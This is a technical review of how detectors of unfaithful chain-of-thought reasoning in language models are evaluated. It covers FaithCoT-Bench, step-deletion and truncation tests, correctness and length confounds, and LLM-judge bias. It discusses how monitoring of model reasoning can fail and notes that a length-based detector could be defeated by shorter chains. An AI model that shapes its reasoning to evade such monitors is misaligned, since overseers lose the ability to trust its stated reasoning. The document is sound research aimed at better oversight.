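Converting the phi of 0.286 that Shen and colleagues called weak to an AUROC makes it easier to compare with detector scores. When wrong answers and unfaithful chains are about equally common, as they are in the paper's counts, the baseline's AUROC is approximately 0.5 + φ/2, so a phi of 0.286 corresponds to the 0.643 calculated earlier. In the release, wrong answers are more common than unfaithful chains, and the baseline's AUROC is slightly higher than this formula gives.

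Whether 0.643 is low depends on how well the detectors do. Shen and colleagues report 96 kappas for methods that alter the prompt or reasoning or use the model's token probabilities. Only 14 exceed the 0.286 that the baseline would get on the paper's counts. This comparison is rough because each kappa covers one model in one subject, where the baseline could do better or worse than it does overall. Those groups are also small, and even random guessing had kappas between −0.21 and 0.07. Still, an association that is weak by ordinary standards can be as strong as the signal that most of these methods provide.

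### How a detector can track correctness without the answer key

An LLM judge may be able to solve the question itself, or at least notice bad algebra, even if its prompt tells it to disregard correctness. Some judges are designed to look for errors. The Step-Judge that Shen and colleagues tested checks whether each step is logically sound. On the algebra problems, its kappa was 0.48 for both open models, which is good by the benchmark's standards. Their other judge, asked directly about faithfulness, did better on the same problems, and they took such gaps as a sign that looking for errors is a different task from judging faithfulness.

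A detector can also track correctness indirectly, through the length of the answer. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Space* that incorrect answers are often longer and that many methods for estimating a model's uncertainty implicitly rely on this, so they report results with and without a control for length. A faithfulness detector whose score rises with the number of steps could likewise pick up wrong answers, even if nobody intended it to.

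A signal can depend on length even when it seems to measure meaning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a count of hedging expressions, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems. The count predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.807. After the researchers removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474. Longer answers contained more of these expressions, so the count reflected length rather than doubt.

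### Biased labels

The calculations so far assume that the human labels are correct. If the annotators judged reasoning more harshly when the answer was wrong, their mistakes favour detectors that respond to wrong answers.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of error mathematically for uncertainty estimates, where the label is whether an answer is correct. If mistakes in the labels are unrelated to a method's scores, they make its AUROC noisier and may pull it towards 0.5, but they do not favour any particular method. If the mistakes and the scores share a cause, the AUROC is biased, and collecting more examples does not remove the bias.

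They then tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. Some of these measured word overlap or similarity with a reference answer, and many of them depended on the answer's length. With such labels, using length as the uncertainty score was competitive with the purpose-built methods. When a language model judged correctness instead, its labels agreed better with human annotators, and length ranked last.

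If the FaithCoT-Bench labels are biased against wrong answers, the baseline's score of 0.70 overstates how well wrong answers predict unfaithfulness. Even without that bias, the score does not measure whether a detector can judge the reasoning itself.

### The precedent from natural language inference

In 2018, researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference, where a system takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a system given only the hypothesis should not do well.

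In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a system on ten datasets of sentence pairs, showing it only one sentence from each pair, the hypothesis. On six of the datasets, it beat the rule of always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a popular dataset of about 550,000 pairs, its accuracy was 69.0%, against 34.3% for that rule. On another dataset, it outperformed the best published system, which had access to both sentences.

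The cause, at least in SNLI, was how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to invent a hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "no", and implied sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". A simple classifier could learn these habits without seeing a premise.

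Gururangan and colleagues then retested three leading systems on the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best system's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% overall to 72.7% on these hard examples. It had therefore benefited from the shortcut, but it must also have learned something else, because the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by construction. That classifier had shown that the overall accuracy was inflated, but a separate test was needed to find out how much skill remained.

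Hypothesis-only models are still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). They are working classifiers that use only information every competing system also has, whereas the correctness baseline uses an answer key that detectors lack. The baseline measures how much a detector could gain from knowing which answers are wrong, but measuring how much a particular detector does gain requires examining its own scores.

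## Why do tests that delete reasoning mark correct answers as unfaithful?

Some perturbation tests delete part or all of a model's reasoning and treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. But if a question is easy for the model, the model will often answer correctly no matter how much of the reasoning is deleted. These tests therefore tend to mark correct answers as unfaithful, whereas human annotators more often give that label to wrong answers.

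### The same answer with and without reasoning

The simplest test deletes the whole chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues had models answer each question with and without written reasoning, and counted how often the two answers matched:

same-answer rate = questions with the same answer both times ÷ all questions

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, and took a high rate as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. The paper used this rate in place of two longer tests, which cut the reasoning short at every step or inserted mistakes, because it took less compute and predicted the results of both.

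"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" compared models' answers with and without reasoning, using Anthropic models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On seven of eight question sets, removing the reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the largest model's. On six of them, it also changed that model's answer more often than the smaller models' answers. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, models gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often when the models were larger or the problems were easier. The paper suggests that people who need faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

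Lanham and colleagues' comparison of eight question sets shows a similar pattern. Their truncation score is 0 if cutting the reasoning short never changes the answer, and it rises the more often the answer changes. The score was 0.44 on AQuA, where the model got 28% of questions right without reasoning, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, where it got 96% right. Across all eight sets, the correlation between accuracy without reasoning and the score, calculated from their figures, is −0.94. The score had little to do with how much the reasoning helped. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the score was the second highest. They suggested that models may rely more on written reasoning for tasks they can't do without it.

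### Bentham and colleagues' replication

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović tested whether the result held for other models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). They measured the same-answer rate on the same eight question sets for three openly available model families: Llama 2, Pythia DPO, and FLAN-T5 (including the larger FLAN-UL2).

Some of the weakest models had very high same-answer rates. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer to every ARC Easy question with and without reasoning, although only 23% of its answers were correct, which is about chance. It evidently tended to choose the same letter regardless of the question. In the version of TruthfulQA that the researchers used, the correct option is always A, and this model got every question right without reasoning. After they shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26%.

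To correct for such habits, they had each model answer twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time, and divided by how often it chose the same letter:

letter repetition = questions with the same letter in both orders ÷ all questions

normalised rate = same-answer rate ÷ letter repetition

Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the original rate (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the normalised rate (R² = 0.740), by which more accurate models looked less faithful. Each data point was one model on one question set.

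Part of this relationship follows from the formula. Suppose every question has four options. A model that always picks A has a same-answer rate of 1 and a letter repetition of 1, so its normalised rate is 1. A model that guesses at random has 0.25 for both, which also gives 1. A model that always knows the right answer has a same-answer rate of 1, but it repeats a letter only when the shuffle leaves the right option in place, about a quarter of the time, so its normalised rate is about 4. The normalised rate therefore rises with how much the model knows, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

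Bentham and colleagues also tried a version without division, in which the options appear in one order with reasoning and in another without it. On ARC Easy, the smallest Pythia model's same-answer rate fell from 100% to 25%, while the largest Llama 2 model's fell only from 92% to 89%. The correlation with accuracy was even stronger (R² = 0.862).

For Llama 2, the original rate and accuracy can be nearly equal. The table gives both as percentages for two sets of science questions, with accuracy measured after reasoning.

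| Llama 2 model | ARC Easy: accuracy | ARC Easy: same answer | OpenBookQA: accuracy | OpenBookQA: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 72.8 | 75.9 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| 13 billion | 83.1 | 82.9 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| 70 billion | 91.8 | 91.9 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

Much of this overlap is unavoidable. The largest model got 92.4% of the ARC Easy questions right without reasoning and 91.8% right with it. Even if it got no question wrong both times, the two answers would have to match on at least 84% of questions. On AQuA, where reasoning raised its accuracy from 26% to 35%, it had the lowest same-answer rate of the three models, at 39%. The ability to answer correctly without written reasoning raises the same-answer rate, and in most of these results that ability went along with accuracy in general.

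Some of the FLAN-T5 results look like errors, because the paper's appendix lists exactly the same ARC Easy figures for two of the larger models as for the smallest one. The R² values may therefore be slightly wrong, though the pattern is also clear in Llama 2.

The results on addition tasks were less clear. Bentham and colleagues generated 2,000 problems for each combination of number length (two or three digits) and how many numbers were added (2, 4, 8 or 16). They tested only Llama 2 because they could not reliably extract answers from the smaller models in the other families. If a model's reasoning becomes unnecessary once the task is easy for it, the most "faithful" model should be smaller for two-digit problems than for three-digit ones, but it was the 13-billion-parameter model for both. The experiment compared only three model sizes, so it could easily have missed a difference.

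Bentham and colleagues argue that a more accurate model's reasoning is not necessarily less faithful. They suggest that capable models may store the content of the reasoning in their parameters and use it whether or not they write it out. The written steps could then accurately describe what the model does internally, and the same-answer rate would still mark them as unfaithful. To test this, they propose finding the parameters that encode each step, altering them, and checking whether the answer changes.

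In a similar, later method described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Tutek and colleagues train a model to forget one reasoning step and then ask the question again without written reasoning. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful. The method works only when a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so every chain it counts as faithful is one that the same-answer test counts as unfaithful.

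### Deleting one step at a time

The step-removal score applies the same idea to a single chain of thought. For a chain with T steps, it is

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer given all steps) − P(answer given all steps except step i)|

where the sum runs over the steps and the answer is the one the model originally gave. A high score means that the answer depends on the individual steps, which is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

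In this invented example, two models each write four reasoning steps, but only the first could solve the problem without them. The table shows the probability each model assigns to its answer after the experimenter deletes a step.

| Step deleted | Model that can solve the problem anyway | Model that leans on its text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Step 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Step 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
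| Step 3 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Step 4 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| **Step-removal score** | **0.02** | **0.35** |

The first model's changes add up to 0.08 and the second's to 1.40, so dividing by four gives scores of 0.02 and 0.35. On the intended interpretation, the first model's reasoning is much less faithful, but that model may have just redone each missing step. The second model may have written an argument for an option it would not otherwise have chosen, so its answer depends entirely on that argument.

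Some versions of the test put an explicit ceiling on the score of a model that already knows the answer. *LIFT* (2025) uses a truncation score, the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability when the experimenter deletes a step and everything after it. For the first step, this is

log P(answer given question and reasoning) − log P(answer given question alone)

The first term is at most zero, so the score can't exceed −log P(answer given question alone). With natural logarithms, this limit is 0.11 for a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before any reasoning, and 1.61 for one that gives it 0.2. *LIFT* correctly says a low score is a sign that the earlier text already determines the answer, but it calls the measure "truncation faithfulness".

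Because the step-removal score uses absolute differences, a deletion that makes the model more confident in its answer raises the score as much as one that makes it less confident. A model whose confidence shifts between options could therefore get a high score without relying on its steps in any consistent way.

### The score against human labels

Angdembay and colleagues compared step-removal scores with the human labels for 633 chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench, all from the two small open models. They used the scores stored in the release because it doesn't include the code that produced them. On 30 chains, scores from their own reconstruction of the method correlated fairly well with the stored scores (0.71).

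Treating low scores as a sign of unfaithfulness, as intended, gave an AUROC of 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389). In about two out of three pairs, then, the answer depended more on the steps in the unfaithful chain than in the faithful one. The AUROC was below 0.5 for both models, at 0.43 and 0.29, but close to chance on the biomedical questions. These are the mean scores in the four groups, with group sizes worked out from other figures in the paper:

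| Group | Chains | Mean step-removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, faithful | 289 | 0.230 |
| Wrong, faithful | 123 | 0.371 |
| Wrong, unfaithful | 147 | 0.397 |
| Correct, unfaithful | 74 | 0.405 |

Correct answers with faithful reasoning have a lower mean score than the other three groups, which are close together. Whether the reasoning is faithful or not, the mean is about 0.27 for all correct answers and 0.39 for all wrong ones. On the intended interpretation, wrong answers therefore have more faithful reasoning, but human annotators labeled reasoning as faithful more often when the answer was correct. This mismatch lowers the pooled AUROC, as it did for the hypothetical detectors that gave wrong answers lower scores.

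This explains only part of the result, because the AUROC is also low among correct answers alone, at 0.333. Among wrong answers it is 0.470, which is indistinguishable from chance. Weighting these two figures by the number of pairs in each group gives about 0.40 for pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. The mixture of correct and wrong answers therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the overall AUROC of 0.349 and the chance level of 0.5. Angdembay and colleagues also found that adjusting for the length of the chains made little difference to the result among correct answers.

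Their explanation for the inversion among correct answers, as in the invented example, is that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again after losing a step, but one that rationalised an answer can't. Correctness may also be only a rough guide to whether a model can solve a question. Some correct answers are lucky, and a lucky answer is likely to change when a step is deleted. If annotators more often label the reasoning behind such answers unfaithful, ability would confound the comparison even among correct answers.

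Angdembay and colleagues found the same inversion when they compared problems the models had solved unaided with problems where a hint had changed a wrong answer to a correct one and the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, and a differently worded hint gave 0.390 and 0.270. Every answer in the comparison is correct, and no annotator chose the labels. But the researchers point out that the comparison favours their explanation. The examples labelled genuine come from problems the models could already solve, so deleting a step should matter little, while the others come from problems the models got wrong before they saw the hint.

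They also cite Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), who found AUROCs below 0.5 for related perturbation tests on examples built to have known labels. So the inversion also occurs outside FaithCoT-Bench and with labels that don't come from human annotators.

### A test with the answer held fixed

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested these measures on pairs of explanations for the same question and answer. In most of their experiments, they added false facts to a model's prompt. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version of the model might be told that she is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first version but not to the second.

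They then applied each measure to one version of the model, using both explanations, and measured how often the faithful one got the higher faithfulness score, where chance is 0.5. The truncation test scored 0.752 with Qwen2.5-7B on this fact-checking task, but between 0.29 and 0.50 in the other seven combinations of two models and four tasks. Replacing the reasoning with filler text gave similarly uneven results, from 0.27 to 0.82. None of the measures they tested, including several that delete nothing, beat chance in every combination.

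Since the answer is the same within each pair, its correctness can't have caused these failures. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting an explanation short can leave an incomplete or nonsensical sentence unlike the model's training text, and that this unfamiliar input lowers the probability of the answer. Their own test also has limits. Most of its explanations were synthetic, written to match the altered facts, and a check suggested that many of the alterations had not worked on one task, which used analogies between cities and countries.

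They also found that yes-or-no versions of the tests did far worse than versions based on probabilities. On fact-checking with Qwen, the truncation test scored 0.752 when they measured the change in probability and 0.030 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. In the yes-or-no version, both explanations will usually get the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. The same-answer test is also yes-or-no, so it too is a poor way to compare individual chains.

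### Is dependence the same as faithfulness?

Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the step-removal score measures how strongly an answer depends on the written reasoning, and that this differs from faithfulness as people judge it. Bentham and colleagues describe a similar, earlier criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argued that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. If so, it is a mistake to validate other detectors against step-removal scores. Angdembay and colleagues found one signal that correlated with the score at 0.87 but did no better than chance against the human labels.

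But dependence is also a reasonable definition of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to influence the answer only through the chain of thought. One of its three conditions is necessity, which means the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer. On this view, a model that answers straight from the question and adds a derivation has written post-hoc reasoning, even if the derivation is sound. Angdembay and colleagues' own definition is also causal. By that standard, the low score of a correct answer could be right and the human label wrong.

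The annotators can't settle this because they saw only the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators used visible signs as a substitute for reasoning they could not observe. A clean, correct solution has few such signs, whether or not the model needed to write it.

Still, a low score is weak evidence that the model ignored its reasoning. Deleting a step tests whether the model could have managed without it, not whether the model used it. Someone who adds up a bill on paper has used the paper, even if they could have done the sum in their head. Later steps also repeat the results of earlier ones. If a model writes "17 × 6 = 102" and then "102 − 20 = 82", deleting the first line leaves 102 in the second, so the score can be low even when the answer depends entirely on the text as a whole.

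High scores are also ambiguous because, in the hint examples, the hint may have shaped the written argument, which may then have produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and Angdembay and colleagues describe its evidence that unmentioned hints still act through the written steps. A high dependence score for such a chain would be accurate, and the chain would be unfaithful because it omitted the hint. The researchers also seem to have calculated these scores with the hint removed from the prompt. Without the hint, the written reasoning was the only source of the hinted answer, so deleting parts of it was bound to have a large effect.

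The inversion therefore shows that step-removal scores and unfaithfulness labels disagree and that neither can replace the other, but it does not show that the labels are right. The case against the score is strongest for confident correct answers, which get low scores whether or not the model used its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues avoid penalising these answers automatically, because they measure unfaithfulness as the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that falls on steps that do not logically support what follows. If a model's total dependence is 0.02 and 0.001 of it falls on such steps, its unfaithfulness is 5%. If the total is 0.35 and 0.07 falls on such steps, it is 20%. In this example, the model that relies less on its text is rated more faithful. However, the share is hard to estimate when total dependence is close to zero, as it tends to be for easy, correct answers.

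## What happens to detectors when correct and incorrect answers are scored separately?

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors on the FaithCoT-Bench labels without separating correct answers from wrong ones, and LLM judges did best. Angdembay and colleagues later scored the two groups separately. Their judge did much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones, and none of their other detectors did measurably better than chance on wrong answers.

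### The benchmark's eleven detectors

Shen and colleagues tested the detectors on four models in four subjects, a total of 16 combinations. The table gives each detector's mean F1, calculated from their results. Three detectors need token probabilities, so they have no results for the commercial models.

| Detector | What it does | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Flags chains at random | 0.40 | 0.25 |
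| Perplexity | Measures how predictable the text is | 0.37 | – |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts wrong steps | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Option shuffling | Reorders the answer options | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Removing steps | Deletes selected steps | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords steps | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Answer tracing | Tracks the answer's probability as steps accumulate | 0.47 | – |
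| Information gain | Measures how much the question helps to predict the reasoning | 0.38 | – |
| Step-Judge | Looks for errors in each step | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Faithful-Judge | Judges whether the whole chain reflects the model's reasoning | 0.72 | 0.52 |

One of the two judges had the highest F1 in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was Gemini's biomedical answers, where the step-removal method scored 0.67 and the better judge scored 0.43. On the open models, five of the other methods did slightly worse than random guessing.

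Faithful-Judge beat Step-Judge in 14 combinations. It lost narrowly on Llama's algebra answers (0.68 to 0.70) and on GPT-4o-mini's TruthfulQA answers (0.526 to 0.534). The algebra result depends on the measure, since Faithful-Judge had the higher kappa there (0.63 to 0.48). The comparison supports Shen and colleagues' view that looking for errors is a different task from judging faithfulness, but it doesn't show that Faithful-Judge ignores correctness. Its advantage may also have come from its instructions, if it used the judging prompt in the paper's appendix. That prompt has the same three labels as the annotators' instruction sheet and very similar definitions.

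Both judges did worse on the commercial models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning. But much of the drop may be due to unfaithful chains being rarer, which tends to lower F1. The F1 of random guessing also fell, from 0.40 to 0.25. On LogiQA, however, Faithful-Judge's kappa was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.59.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On GPT-4o-mini's algebra answers, Faithful-Judge has an accuracy of 63% and a kappa of 0.46, but if every verdict is yes or no, kappa can be at most 0.35 at that accuracy. The prompt also allowed the verdict "uncertain", and how the researchers counted those verdicts may explain the discrepancy.

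### What the audit measured

Angdembay and colleagues ran their judge on all 1,303 labelled chains in the May 2026 release. They compared most of their other signals on the same 633 Llama and Qwen chains that they used for the step-removal score.

Besides the step-removal score, they calculated prefix instability, which measures how much the probabilities of the answer options change from one step to the next. For a chain with T steps, it is

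prefix instability = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ ‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖

where pₜ is the list of option probabilities after step t, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes. If two options go from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, that step contributes 0.6. Like the step-removal score, it was supposed to be higher for faithful chains but turned out to be higher for unfaithful ones, so the researchers reversed both signals. They chose the direction once, on the full data, and kept it when they split the answers.

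Another signal uses a natural language inference model to count the steps that don't follow from the question and the earlier steps. Two more come from a map of which earlier steps each step relies on: one measures how close the map is to a simple line, and the other measures how far back a step reaches. The researchers also corrupted the step that had the most weight in this map and tested whether the answer stayed the same, but this separated faithful from unfaithful chains less well than the step-removal score. They used the number of steps as a trivial baseline.

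The uncertainty interval for the AUROC comes from a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples of chains from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the AUROC for each. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

### The scores, together and apart

The table gives AUROCs, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper reports them. All rows except the last use the 633 chains, of which 363 have correct answers and 270 wrong ones.

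| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness baseline | 0.696 (0.66–0.73) | 0.5 by construction | 0.5 by construction |
| Step-removal score, reversed | 0.651 (0.61–0.70) | 0.667 (0.59–0.74) | 0.530 (0.46–0.60) |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 (0.58–0.67) | 0.659 (0.59–0.73) | 0.481 (0.41–0.55) |
| Number of steps | 0.575 (0.53–0.62) | 0.622 (0.55–0.69) | 0.547 (0.48–0.62) |
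| Unsupported steps | 0.569 (0.52–0.62) | 0.626 (0.56–0.70) | 0.541 (0.48–0.61) |
| Furthest reach back | 0.543 (0.50–0.59) | 0.562 (0.49–0.63) | 0.493 (0.42–0.56) |
| Closeness to a line | 0.530 (0.48–0.58) | 0.535 (0.46–0.61) | 0.470 (0.40–0.54) |
| LLM judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 (0.57–0.70) |
| LLM judge, all 1,303 chains | 0.782 (0.76–0.81) | 0.830 (0.79–0.87) | 0.679 (0.63–0.72) |

On all answers together, the correctness baseline scored higher than every signal except the judge. To test whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers computed an interval for each difference by calculating both AUROCs on the same bootstrap samples. The baseline beat prefix instability by 0.071 (0.018 to 0.122) and the count of unsupported steps by 0.128 (0.069 to 0.187). Its lead of 0.045 over the step-removal score could be due to chance, because the interval includes zero (−0.006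 to 0.098). On all 1,303 chains, the judge beat the baseline's 0.703 by 0.079 (0.043 to 0.117). The researchers did not correct these intervals for the number of comparisons, so those that come close to zero should be read with some caution.

Among correct answers, the step-removal score, prefix instability and the count of unsupported steps were moderately informative, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67. The judge's AUROC was considerably higher, at 0.83.

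Among wrong answers, the AUROC interval for every signal except the judge includes 0.5, which is chance level. These signals may still be useful, since the step-removal score's interval extends to 0.60. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many wrong answers. A text classifier trained on the labels also failed to beat chance on wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.446 and 0.474.

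The judge fell from 0.830 to 0.679 on the full set of chains. On the chains used for the other signals, it fell to 0.635, which is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. The judge is still the only detector on those chains whose interval excludes 0.5, but its interval overlaps with several of the others. The paper reports no direct test of the judge against another signal on wrong answers.

A detector may be detectably better than chance on only one group even if it performs equally well on both, so the researchers also tested the difference between groups. The step-removal score did better on correct answers by 0.136 (0.035 to 0.235), prefix instability by 0.178 (0.078 to 0.279), and the judge by 0.152 (0.089 to 0.211). The difference for unsupported steps was 0.085, but its interval includes zero (−0.013 to 0.182), so this signal may perform about equally on both groups.

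### How much the pooled scores owed to correctness

The reversed step-removal score has an AUROC of about 0.60 when only pairs of answers that are both correct or both wrong are compared, and 0.65 on all answers. For prefix instability, the corresponding AUROCs are about 0.58 and 0.63. The lower figures are averages of the AUROCs for correct and incorrect answers, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. They are approximate because the pooled and separate results seem to use slightly different versions of the labels.

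Correctness accounts for a third or more of these two signals' advantage over chance, but not all of it. The count of unsupported steps performs almost the same when correct and incorrect answers are scored separately. Angdembay and colleagues' conclusion that such signals "largely" re-detect correctness is therefore too strong, although they are right that none has been shown to work on wrong answers.

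Correctness inflated the judge's score only slightly. On the full set, the same average is 0.76, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.78. The pooled figure is misleading mainly because it hides the gap between the two groups. Someone who read only the 0.78 would expect the judge to rank about four out of five pairs correctly, but it ranks about two out of three correctly when both answers are wrong.

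### The length of the reasoning

The count of unsupported steps appears to measure mostly length. A ten-step chain with four unsupported steps gets a higher score than a five-step chain with two, although the proportion of unsupported steps is the same. Across the benchmark, the count and the number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89.

When Angdembay and colleagues used the proportion of unsupported steps instead, the AUROC fell to 0.528 on correct answers and 0.507 on wrong ones, neither distinguishable from chance. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.620 on correct answers and 0.505 on wrong ones. Unfaithful chains with correct answers therefore tend to be longer, and the inference model seems to add little information beyond length. A detector based on length would be easy to defeat, because a model could write shorter chains without making them more faithful.

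Prefix instability's AUROC on correct answers fell only from 0.659 to 0.648 after the researchers adjusted for length, and the step-removal score was similarly stable.

### Models and subjects

Separating answers by correctness does not remove every confounder. On wrong answers, the judge's pooled AUROC of 0.679 is higher than its AUROC for any single model:

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Judge's AUROC on wrong answers |
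|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.641 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.657 |

The average, weighted by the number of chains, is 0.634. The pooled figure is higher because it also includes comparisons between chains from different models. If one model's wrong answers are more often unfaithful and the judge also gives that model higher scores, these comparisons raise the AUROC even if the judge cannot distinguish between two chains from the same model.

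The judge's results also vary by subject:

| Subject | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.799 | 0.624 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.724 | 0.604 |
| Biomedicine | 0.714 | 0.636 |

The average drop from correct to wrong answers is 0.109 within subjects and 0.152 when the subjects are combined, so part of the overall drop comes from the mix of subjects. Removing the biomedical questions, which are hard for the judge and mostly have wrong answers, still leaves a drop of 0.140 (0.070 to 0.209), so they cannot account for most of it.

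Algebra is an exception, with almost no drop. This result may be unreliable because the benchmark paper counted only 11 wrong algebra answers with faithful reasoning. If it holds up, a judge may be able to tell whether the reasoning behind a wrong answer is faithful when the steps are easy to check.

On wrong answers, the other signals' results for individual models and subjects are scattered around chance, including the results for commercial models. Each combination of model and subject has few chains, so a signal that worked in only one subject could easily have gone unnoticed.

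### Other checks on the audit

Replacing the benchmark's four-way codes with its yes-or-no label changed little. On correct answers, the results for the step-removal score and prefix instability stayed at about 0.66, and the result for the count of unsupported steps fell to 0.600. On wrong answers, all the signals remained close to chance. But both labels came from the same annotators, so this check cannot reveal a bias in their judgement.

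The labels may also be less reliable for wrong answers. The two versions differ on faithfulness for 36 of the 514 wrong answers (7.0%) and 20 of the 789 correct ones (2.5%). Mislabelled chains usually pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so some of the detectors' apparent weakness on wrong answers could come from the labels. Angdembay and colleagues do not test this explanation, but a second team of annotators could do so by labelling the same chains independently.

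The researchers also calculated precision, the share of flagged chains that are actually unfaithful, averaged over different cut-offs. Random flagging would give a precision equal to the share of unfaithful chains in the group. On correct answers, where 20% of chains are unfaithful, the three informative signals had average precisions of 0.35 to 0.39. This is better than random, but roughly three out of five flags would still be false alarms. On wrong answers, where 54% are unfaithful, the signals had average precisions of 0.52 to 0.59, about what random flagging would give.

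The four models answered the same questions, so their chains are not fully independent. But resampling whole questions instead of single chains barely changed the judge's AUROC interval on wrong answers (0.633 to 0.726). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also evaluated 340 of its own chains. Without them, its AUROC was 0.814 on correct answers and 0.675 on wrong ones.

None of these checks shows that the result holds beyond FaithCoT-Bench. Angdembay and colleagues tested the count of unsupported steps on 40 public examples from GRACE, a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, and got AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. That sample has only eight unfaithful steps, so the result is almost no evidence either way. The models in FaithCoT-Bench are small or inexpensive and date from 2024 and 2025, and the judge dates from July 2024. Unfaithful reasoning from newer models may show different signs, and a newer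 judge may be better at finding them.

### Are judges swayed by the final answer?

The judge's scores partly tracked wrong answers even though it was told in its prompt that correctness was not the question. Its AUROC of 0.679 among chains with wrong answers reflects some other information, because correctness could not separate those chains. But the AUROCs within each group can't rule out a bias towards correct answers. If a judge took 20 points off the unfaithfulness score of every chain with a correct answer, the ranking within each group would stay the same, and so would both AUROCs. With a fixed cut-off of 50, however, the judge would miss more of the unfaithful chains that end in correct answers.

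*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests seven LLM judges, defines fallacy oversight as a bias in which a judge ignores logical errors in the steps and attends only to whether the final result is correct. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for systems that check solutions in mathematics and engineering, includes solutions with correct results but flawed derivations. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts these solutions, and using its verdicts as training rewards would reward the flawed derivations. Both papers are about whether reasoning is valid, not whether the model used it, but a faithfulness judge with the same bias would tend to pass post-hoc reasoning whenever the answer was right.

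To assess the reasoning, a judge may also need to know whether the answer is correct. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that checking a chain is usually harder than checking its answer, because it means verifying many intermediate steps. A model that cannot tell whether the answer is right is therefore unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. The audit's results by subject are consistent with this, since the judge did best on algebra, where it could probably do the calculation itself. If so, the judge's scores may track correctness partly because it is competent, and a judge whose scores don't track correctness might just be weak.

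The bias doesn't always favour correct answers. *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about images, compared an LLM judge with six human annotators on 198 responses. In 56 of them, the judge rated the faithfulness of the reasoning low and the annotators rated it high. The judge worked from a list of the objects in the image and their relations, and it marked down chains that reached the right answer without using those relations. The annotators looked at the image and found the same chains reasonable. The paper attributes the disagreement to this difference in evidence, but the annotators had also seen the correct answer, which could have made them more lenient.

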